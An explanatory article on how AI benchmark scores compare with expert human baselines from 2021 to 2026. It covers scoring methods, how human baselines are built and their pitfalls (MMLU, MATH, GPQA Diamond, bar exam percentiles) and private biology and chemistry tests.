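# AI benchmark scores compared with expert human scores, 2021 to 2026

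## Benchmarks, and what language models could do in 2021

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks also have human scores on the same tasks for comparison. In 2021 the best models scored far below qualified people on tests of academic knowledge and mathematics. By early 2026, the leading models had reached or passed the established human scores on several long-running benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The significance of that change depends on how testers produce the scores and where the scores started.

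The basic operation of a language model is simple to state. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, give the standard formulation. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

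Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the text in the training data becomes more probable. To write, the model picks the next token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 with 280 billion. None of the three was trained to take exams.

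### From a question to a score

To put an exam question to a language model, a tester writes a prompt, which is a text that the answer would naturally continue. The prompt may include worked examples, and the number of examples can affect the score. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one solved example (one-shot), and with as many solved examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The examples show the model what sort of answer should come next but do not change its parameters. Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot and sometimes zero-shot testing made the fairest comparison with people, although they gave most prominence to their few-shot results.

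*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. To test GPT-3, the researchers used a prompt that named the subject, showed up to five solved questions, added the unsolved one and ended with "Answer:". They then compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counted the most likely letter as its answer. Under this procedure, the model writes nothing and cannot leave a question blank.

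Questions without answer options need a different scoring method. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on MATH, a set of competition problems, by having it write text with its final answer inside a box command. A program extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the answer key, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same and ignoring spaces and missing units. The steps before the box don't count toward the score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a framework for running many benchmarks, includes eight solved problems in its standard MATH prompt. In one of its sample items, the model must evaluate the binomial coefficient "n choose n", and the only acceptable output is 1.

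A score can also depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets and what tools it has. One example is GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In the baseline method of *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the model writes one solution and a program checks the final number. In the alternative, the model writes many solutions, a second model trained to recognise correct ones ranks them, and only the top-ranked solution counts. All the models had a calculator that did the arithmetic when their output called for it. OpenAI found that a 6-billion-parameter model with 100 candidate solutions per problem slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model with a single attempt.

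The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. The chance level is 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options and close to zero on MATH, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

### MMLU and MATH

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and for the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for graduate schools. In one high-school mathematics question, 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, and the test-taker must work out how many daps are worth 42 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The answer is 40, because 42 baps are worth 70 yaps, which are worth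 40 daps. In a professional medicine question, a patient has low blood calcium after a thyroid operation, and the test-taker must infer which of four blood vessels the surgeon damaged.

The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on this test, no better than guessing. The full model scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model further trained on question-answering data, scored 48.9%. Both models' scores varied widely by subject. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations but then gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

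How good is 43.9% on a four-option test? Suppose a candidate knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. The expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For GPT-3 this is (0.439 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.25, the result a candidate would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. The same correction lowers UnifiedQA's score from 48.9% to about 32%. The formula makes the crude assumption that a candidate either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but knowledge is rarely all or nothing. A candidate who can always rule out two wrong options, but no more, will score 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%. The corrected figure is safest read as a rescaled score on which guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 100.

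The prompt also contributed to GPT-3's result. Without worked examples, the same model scored about 37.7%, six points lower. The test set has 14,079 questions, so the sampling error on a score in this range is about 0.4 of a point, and a six-point difference is far too large to be chance. Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models are prepared differently. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, higher than a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, but Hendrycks and colleagues had trained GPT-2 further on question-answering data and had given GPT-3 only a prompt.

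In 2021, the best models answered fewer than half the questions correctly until December, when Rae and colleagues reported a score of 60.0% for Gopher with five worked examples, or about 47% after correcting for guessing. The estimate then in use for human experts was 89.8%.

MATH was much harder for the models. It has 12,500 problems from US high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different groups of two he can choose. There is one group with two yellows and six with two different colours, so the answer is 7. Most of the problems require some insight of this kind about how to set up the count or the equation, not just routine use of school methods.

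The first models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. GPT-3 scored 5.2% with a few-shot prompt. GPT-2, a model more than a hundred times smaller, scored 6.9% after Hendrycks and colleagues first trained it on a large supplementary collection of mathematics exercises. No model scored above about 15% even on the easiest level. The written solutions were often readable and on topic but wrong, and asking a model to write out its steps before answering lowered its accuracy. From the trend in their results, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% by size alone, which they called impractical. They concluded that large gains would require new methods.

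Gopher followed the same pattern, improving most over earlier models in reading comprehension, the humanities and medicine, and least in mathematics, logic and common sense. It did worse than smaller models in the same family on high-school mathematics, one of the MMLU subjects.

### How well the models wrote

The smallest language models of 2019 produced barely coherent paragraphs, but the short articles that GPT-3 wrote a year later were more coherent.

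OpenAI announced GPT-2 as a model that "generates coherent paragraphs of text", and the samples it published, which staff had picked by hand, stayed coherent for a page or more. OpenAI also reported repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. Getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. These are a developer's impressions, but outside evidence agrees with them for the smallest version. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) paid trained readers to mark every faulty stretch in short news passages. Text from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 was so often incoherent that there was little opportunity for self-contradiction.

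Brown and colleagues tested whether readers could distinguish news articles written by GPT-3 from those written by people. They took 25 headlines with subtitles from the website newser.com and had models of several sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. Around 80 Americans per model then judged whether each article came from a person or a machine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Readers were correct 76% of the time for the smallest model's articles and 52% of the time for those of the full GPT-3, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%. To check that readers were paying attention, the team also included a deliberately bad model, whose articles readers correctly identified 86% of the time. In a second round with articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52% for GPT-3, compared with 88% for the bad model.

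GPT-3's developer designed and ran this test, but an independent group got the same answer. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed stories, news and recipes to 780 online workers and asked whether a person or a model wrote each text. The workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3. Brief training with examples raised the GPT-3 figure to 55% at best.

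In a sample of readers' explanations for their judgments, Clark and colleagues found nearly twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. Different readers cited the same feature as proof of human and of machine authorship. Readers who took more time noticed more. When Dou and colleagues ran all models on identical settings, GPT-3's passages contained more factual errors, lapses of common sense and incoherent stretches than human ones did. But the result depended heavily on how GPT-3 chose each token. When it always chose the most likely one, it did worse than the largest GPT-2. With a penalty for repeated words added, readers marked about as few errors in its text as in the human text. By 2020, it seems, a well-configured GPT-3 could write a paragraph of news that an ordinary reader would accept.

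GPT-3's longer text was weaker. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that its samples sometimes repeated themselves, contradicted themselves, lost coherence over long enough passages or included irrelevant sentences. They did not say at what length these problems began, and none of the experiments above went much beyond 500 words, so the claim that longer text was weaker rests mostly on the developers' own reading.

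GPT-3 was less accurate on arithmetic problems that took more steps. It added two-digit numbers without error and three-digit numbers correctly 80.2% of the time, but it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. On expressions with three single-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8), it scored 21.3%. OpenAI gave a plausible reason in October 2021: a model that produces a solution token by token has no mechanism for correcting a mistake, and everything after the mistake builds on it. This does more harm in a calculation than in ordinary prose, because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

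### Scores and human figures at the end of 2021

The models did outscore people on some tests. GPT-3 scored above the average college applicant on analogy questions from the SAT, a US admissions exam, and Gopher slightly outscored paid online workers on RACE-h, a set of high-school reading comprehension questions. The human scores in the table come from very different groups of people, some of them tiny, and the expert score for MMLU is partly guesswork.

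| Test | Chance level | Model scores | Human figures quoted at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 25% | GPT-3 43.9%; UnifiedQA 48.9%; Gopher 60.0% (December 2021) | Online workers 34.5%; experts 89.8% (estimate) |
| MATH (competition problems) | Near 0% | GPT-3 5.2%; GPT-2 with extra mathematics training 6.9% | Six university students, from 40% to 90% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Near 0% | OpenAI's system with 100 candidate solutions 55% | Small sample of children aged 9 to 12, 60% |
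| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 25% | GPT-3 46.8%; Gopher 71.6% | Online workers 69.4%; estimated ceiling 94.2% |
| SAT analogies | 20% | GPT-3 65.2% | Average college applicant 57% |

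## What counts as an expert human score

An expert baseline is the score that qualified people got, or that researchers estimate they would get, on the same benchmark as the models. Two figures often called expert baselines are the 89.8% quoted for MMLU, which is an estimate rather than a score from experts who took the test, and the 90% quoted for MATH, which is a student's score on 20 of its problems.

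Researchers determine expert human scores in several ways. They may estimate a score from the results of other exams. They may average individual experts' scores to show how a typical member of the group performs, or report the best individual score, which depends a good deal on who took part. They may also combine several people's answers into a committee score, either by vote or by counting a task as solved if any member solved it. Or they may instead report the model's percentile in a population of test takers.

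The choice can move the figure by tens of points without any change in the people or the questions. Suppose three experts each have a 70% chance of answering any given question correctly, independently of one another. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three experts who each answer 70% of questions correctly, and whose errors are independent, score 78.4% by majority vote. If the group gets credit whenever any member is right, it scores 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. Voting helps only when the experts make different mistakes, so three experts who all know the same 70% of the material still score 70%. If three experts are each right only 40% of the time, again with independent errors, voting lowers their score to 35.2%.

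The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human baselines from the literature, lists two different kinds of figures as scores of expert committees. The first, 35% on a set of very hard math problems called FrontierMath, is the combined score of several teams of mathematicians. The second, 79.6% on the finance benchmark PRBench, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other rather than a test score.

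Developers can also get a committee score from one model by running it many times on each problem and taking the most common answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. On a US high-school mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% with the most common answer from 64 attempts. The 83% is a committee score, so comparing it with the average of individual students would favor the model.

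### The human figures for MMLU and MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated MMLU's expert score of 89.8% from the exams used as sources for its questions. Where they had data on real test takers, they used the 95th percentile score, which is around 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Elsewhere, they made an "educated guess". The estimate represents a different strong candidate in each of 57 subjects, so hardly anyone could match it alone. It is also less precise than its decimal place suggests, because it relies partly on guesses. The only human score from people who took the test itself is the online workers' 34.5%, which falls to about 13% after correcting for guessing.

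MATH's human figures do come from people taking the test, but very few of them. Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 randomly chosen problems, one hour and no calculator. The students got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right, an average of 72%. Later writers mostly quote the two ends of this range. The 40% belongs to a computer science doctoral student who does not especially like mathematics, and the 90% to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. (The other student with 18 had competed several times in the US olympiad.)

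Because 20 problems is a small sample, the gold medallist's score of 18 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Both misses were arithmetic errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in theory, given enough time. The 90% therefore reflects having three minutes a problem and calculating by hand more than any limit on what a gold medallist can solve. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists both the 40% and the 90% as baselines for MATH's hardest level, although the students worked on problems from all five levels.

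### How GPQA's builders chose its questions

GPQA, a science test that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, has much better human data. Its name stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. The builders wanted questions that specialists could answer and that other clever people could not, even with a search engine. They proceeded in steps:

1. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a four-option question in their own field.
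2. A second specialist in that field answered it and gave feedback, and the writer could revise the question.
3. A third specialist answered the revised version.
4. Three people with comparable training in other fields tried the question, with unrestricted use of the web.
5. The builders used all these answers to decide which questions to keep.

GPQA usually refers to a set of 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual summary of the human results. Experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect. People from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. GPQA's creators also selected a harder subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond, which has become the standard version for testing models. A question qualified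 if both experts who attempted it answered correctly and most of the people from outside the field did not.

This rule changes the human scores as well as the difficulty, because whether a person gets a question right depends partly on luck. Keeping the questions that experts got right keeps their lucky guesses and removes their careless slips, which raises their score. The rule has the opposite effect on the outsiders' score. On Diamond, experts scored 81.2% and outsiders 21.9%, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list.

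The outsiders' figure is below the 25% that blind guessing would earn. Tempting wrong options might explain some of that, but the filter could do it unaided. Suppose that all the questions were equally hard for outsiders and that each of the three had a 34% chance on every one. The chance that none of them is right is 0.66³, or 0.287, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or 0.444. Among the questions that survive the filter, the outsiders' recorded score would be

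(0.444 / 3) / (0.287 + 0.444) ≈ 0.20

That is 20%, close to the published 21.9%, although a new group of outsiders would still get 34% on the same questions. The real questions surely differed in difficulty, so some of the drop is genuine, but the recorded scores can't show how much.

The experts averaged 81.2% on the Diamond questions. With two experts answering each of the 198 questions, that implies about 74 wrong answers out of 396, so the builders must have included questions that an expert at first got wrong. When selecting questions, they most likely counted experts as correct if they conceded their mistake after seeing the answer, much as they did in raising 65% to 74%.

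### Several expert scores for one test

The best way to check a selected score is to test new experts. In 2024, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, 11.5 percentage points lower than the original experts.

Could the difference be chance? For a score p on n questions, the usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For the original experts this gives

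√(0.812 × 0.188 / 198) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 76% to 87%. The standard error for OpenAI's experts is 3.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.3 points, and a gap of 11.5 is 2.7 times that. Chance is an unlikely explanation. A drop is what one would expect from people whose own answers had no part in choosing the questions, but OpenAI's experts may also have been less motivated or more hurried. Its announcement gave no number of participants, rate of pay or time limit. The formula also treats the questions as the only source of chance and ignores the luck of which experts took part, so the true uncertainty is larger.

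| Score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Experts in the question's field | GPQA, usually quoted for the main set of 448 |
| 74% | The same experts, after discounting errors they identified in retrospect | As above |
| 34% | Doctoral-level people from other fields, with web access | As above |
| 81.2% | Experts whose answers helped to select the questions | Diamond, 198 |
| 21.9% | People from other fields whose answers helped to select the questions | Diamond, 198 |
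| 69.7% | Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond, 198 |

OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond, but whether it did depends on which of these expert scores is used. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, which is above 69.7% but below 81.2%. OpenAI added that the result meant o1 was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", not that it was more capable than a PhD in general.

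People who report scores often mix the figures up. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely used implementation of the test, gives the expert score as 65% at the top of the page but further down attributes 69.7% to the original paper. *All evaluations*, from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, applies the 65% and 34% figures to Diamond. When OpenAI introduced a later science benchmark, it cited an "expert baseline of 70%" for GPQA as if the figure dated from the test's release. Leading models now score above every figure in the table, so the confusion mostly affects when they are said to have overtaken experts.

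Model scores have sampling error too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the standard error on its own GPQA results at around 2 to 3 points. The standard error on the human score is 2.8 points, so a model would need to lead by about seven points before chance became an implausible explanation. Comparing results question by question would detect smaller differences, since the people and the model answer the same questions, but it requires the individual human answers.

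### Field, time, tools and pay

Both groups in the original GPQA study had doctoral-level training, but one scored 65% and the other 34% because only the first was answering questions in its own field. "PhD-level" is therefore a loose description of a score. The 65% also combines biologists' answers on biology, physicists' on physics and chemists' on chemistry. A scientist who got 65% in one field and 34% in the other two would average about 44% on a test that weighted them equally. A model that scored 55% would be behind the experts as GPQA counts them but well ahead of that scientist.

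Time limits can matter as much as training. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tests reading comprehension with 503 four-option questions about long documents, including novels, financial reports and collections of computer code. The median document had 54,000 words, which would take over three hours to read at an ordinary pace. Human experts scored 53.7%. They could search within the files, and after 15 minutes they could reply that they did not know, which they did on 8% of the questions. Counting a quarter of those replies as correct, as expected from guessing, would raise the score to about 55.7%.

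These experts were 24 reviewers whom Bai and colleagues selected by subject and year of study from a pool of 97 people. Everyone in the pool held or was studying for a bachelor's degree at a top university. Reviewers received a flat 25 yuan per question, subject to random checks, so they had little financial reason to persist with a hard one. Their median time was six to nine minutes in every task category. Question writers earned a 50 yuan bonus when both the reviewer and most of the screening models failed to answer correctly. If a reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the writer had to make the question harder. This happened to 7% of submissions and probably lowered the human score by a few points.

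Bai and colleagues reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, surpassed the experts with 57.7%. The standard error of the four-point difference is about three points, so the lead is weak even at face value. The breakdown by difficulty is harder still to interpret. People scored 100% on the "Easy" questions and o1-preview scored 66.8%, while on the "Hard" questions people scored 25.1% and o1-preview scored 52.1%. But a question counted as hard only if the human reviewer had failed to solve it within ten minutes, so people were bound to score poorly on those questions.

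The clearest experiment on testing conditions tested ordinary online participants, rather than experts, on questions about images. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 items from ten benchmarks and varied how people saw them. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the human score from the first condition and 6 beat the score from the second.

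Screen size may also matter. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Participants in HumanVQA never exceeded 60.6%, even with only two options. They saw the images at a fixed size of at most 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, and Kang and colleagues suggest that some targets were too small to make out. The original V\* study may have been careful, but few reports give enough detail to tell. Of the 101 reports introducing image benchmarks that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human score, 28 had one without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit.

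The conditions under which models are tested vary too. OpenAI gave the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics to a version of o1 trained for programming. With the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

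Another weakness of percentiles is that they depend on the population chosen for comparison. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a lawyer licensing test used in many US states, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the exam, in which multiple-choice questions and essays each count for half of the total.

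The bar exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that a score near 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, but at about the 68th percentile on the July chart. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers.

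July candidates include repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-timers alone. Their average score was 287.6. No one publishes the standard deviation of their scores, but one can infer it from the pass rate by assuming the scores are normally distributed. It equals (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the pass mark's distance from the average in standard deviations, which follows from the share of candidates who failed. Using New York's pass mark and pass rate, Martínez put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

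To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, one must also remove everyone who failed. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who passed, the share below GPT-4 is therefore

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

Martínez's abstract gives this figure as the 48th percentile, but the paper's main results and the arithmetic both give the 45th.

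| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The score of 298 is itself uncertain. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%, but the result changed with the prompt. A bare instruction to answer the question gave 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples gave 79.5%. These scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers on the multiple-choice half of the exam. The essay marks are more doubtful. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric and reported no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays the model had written. They compared its essays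 with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown.

The researchers who ran the original test reject the 68th-percentile conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, a news report on the dispute. The February comparison is real, and GPT-4 passes the exam on every version of the calculation. But most people in the February group have already failed the exam, so they represent lawyers poorly, and the July figure seems the better headline figure. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, unlike the estimates for first-timers and for those who passed. Test conditions also differ between people and the model in all four rows, and choosing another population wouldn't change that. People sit the bar exam without books, while a model retains much of what it learned from legal texts in training.

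### Checking an "above expert" claim

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes requirements for human baselines. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and the conditions they worked under. They should also describe any important differences between the human test and the model's. Few benchmark reports go that far, so readers usually have to do some of the checking themselves:

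1. Look for the people. If there were none, the figure is an estimate, and a model has beaten a forecast of human performance. If there were some, find out what "expert" meant. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, is a good model here: it describes one of its human teams as five PhD holders in mathematics and computer science, and others by their olympiad medals.
2. Match the statistic. An average of individuals belongs beside a model's average over single attempts, and a committee score beside a vote among several attempts.
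3. Match the questions, including the subset and the answer format. In HumanVQA, restoring the original answer options in place of two lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points.
4. Find out whether the human answers helped to choose the questions. If they did, prefer a score from people who came to the test later.
5. Compare time, tools, pay and number of attempts, and ask which side each difference favours.
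6. Calculate the standard error on both scores. A lead of less than about twice their combined error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), is best treated as a tie.
7. For a percentile, get the name of the population and work out who is missing from it.

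## Tests of academic knowledge and graduate science

At the end of 2021, the highest score on MMLU was Gopher's 60.0%, almost 30 points below the 89.8% estimated for experts. Models closed the gap in two years. The table gives the scores that developers reported for their own models, using testing procedures that differed from row to row.

| Date | Model | Developer | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
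| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 67.5% |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 69.3% |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Google | 75.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | 90.0% with 32 solutions per question; 83.7% with one answer |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 90.8% |

Gemini Ultra's 90.0% was the first to exceed the expert score, which was estimated rather than measured. The model generated 32 solutions to each question, and the most common answer counted if enough solutions agreed. Otherwise, the model's single most likely answer counted. With five worked examples and one answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. A more cautious date for passing the expert estimate is September 2024, when o1-preview scored 90.8% with one attempt per question.

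In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". By January 2025, models were scoring over 90% on it, and Phan and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for building a much harder exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

MMLU-Pro, a 2024 revision of MMLU, has over 12,000 questions and ten answer options instead of four. The extra options lower the chance level from 25% to 10% and reduce the credit for partial knowledge. A candidate who can rule out only two wrong options, and guesses among the rest, will average 50% on four-option questions but 12.5% on ten-option ones. Stanford HAI reports that models' accuracy is typically 16% to 33% lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The harder test also separated models better at first. Two versions of GPT-4 that were one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Changes in the wording of the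 prompt moved scores by about 2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU.

By early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored at least 87%, led by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 91.2%. o1, a model from 2024, was third with 89.3%, ahead of OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2 with 87.4%. The test has 12,000 questions, so the sampling error is only about 0.3 points, too small to explain that gap. Differences in how testers ran the two models are a more likely cause than greater knowledge in o1, and at this level they can outweigh differences in knowledge. Stanford HAI gives no human score for MMLU-Pro, so the 91.2% can't be compared with expert performance.

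### GPQA Diamond

GPQA's science questions stayed difficult for longer than MMLU's, considering how much better models already were when GPQA appeared. In November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% of GPQA correctly, and between 36% and 39% of the harder Diamond set, depending on the prompt. Its score on the full test was slightly above the 34% that scientists from other fields scored with web access. After correction for guessing, GPT-4's 39% falls to about 19%.

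Scores then rose by about 50 points in little over a year. Anthropic reported 50.4% for its Claude 3 Opus model in March 2024, and OpenAI's o1 reached 77.3% that September. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% and became the first model to exceed the highest published expert score, 81.2%. The selection of questions had probably inflated that expert score. The best model score in 2025 was 93%.

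Progress since then has been too small to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June with the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5, averaged over five runs. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 94.5% in April, according to a Hacker News user's summary of Anthropic's figures, posted as *System Card* (be7a, 2026). The same summary lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 92.8%. The test has 198 questions, so Mythos 5 and its predecessor differ by less than one question, and the leading models of the three companies are within four questions of each other.

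Anthropic now regards GPQA Diamond as saturated, meaning that top models score too near the maximum for the test to separate them, and plans to stop reporting it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also calls GPQA clearly saturated, though it credits the test with "remarkable staying power". It argues that the whole approach of using text-only questions with easily graded answers that human experts can work out within several hours is obsolete. Artificial Analysis' methodology document, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests.

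One recent GPQA score is far lower because the model's safeguards blocked questions, not because it lacked scientific knowledge. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version on general release, has safeguards that block many questions about biology and chemistry. The testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5 with an optional setting that passed blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI. With that setting on, Fable 5 scored 93.18%. When every refusal was counted as a failure, it scored 55.56%, a difference of about 75 questions. The lower score fairly describes how the product would perform without the older model, but it is a poor measure of what Fable 5 knows.

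### Private tests in biology and chemistry

GPQA's questions have been public since 2023 and offer four answer options, both of which make it easier to score well without the knowledge the questions are meant to test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, runs tests that avoid both problems.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives expert baselines of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The experts had PhDs in relevant topics or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. They were tested on two privately developed question sets, one for each subject, with over 280 open-ended questions each. The questions cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools.

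In 2022 models scored well below the biologists. The first model to pass them did so in early 2024, and by 2025 the best was ahead by 60%. This is a relative figure. The institute plots each model's distance from the expert score as a fraction of that score, so +0.6 in biology means

0.38 × (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.61

or about 61% of the available marks. (The figure for 2022 is −0.4, or about 23%. Read as percentage points, it would put the models' score below zero.) The lead over the experts is therefore about 23 percentage points. With 280 questions the standard error of each score is about 3 points and that of the difference about 4, so sampling of questions can't account for the lead. The 60% applies only to biology. The institute described chemistry as "quickly catching up" and gave no comparable number for it in the text.

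One reason 61% on this test should count for more than 94% on GPQA Diamond is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include questions that have been online for years and discussions of their answers. Questions that the institute kept private are much less likely to be in the training data.

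Leaving out the answer options also makes a test harder. If a physics question asks for an energy and its four options differ by factors of a thousand, a rough estimate is enough to pick the right one, and a test-taker with no estimate can still guess. Without options, the test-taker has to produce the answer. This also makes the human score easier to interpret. A score of 38% on an open-ended test includes almost no lucky guesses, while an expert who scored 38% on four-option questions might have known only about 17% of the answers and guessed the rest.

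The order in which models overtook experts is hard to reconcile with the idea that they merely memorised the public tests. Models passed the institute's biologists on its private test in early 2024, almost a year before o3 passed the expert score of 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, which is public. If leaked answers had driven the rise in scores, models should have overtaken experts on public tests first and on private ones later, or never. The comparison is loose, because the two expert scores come from different people and the GPQA one is probably too high.

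Outsiders can't check a private test's answer key or repeat the experiment. Open-ended answers also need a grader, who may give credit for length or fluency. The best evidence is probably the agreement between the private and public tests, because they have different weaknesses.

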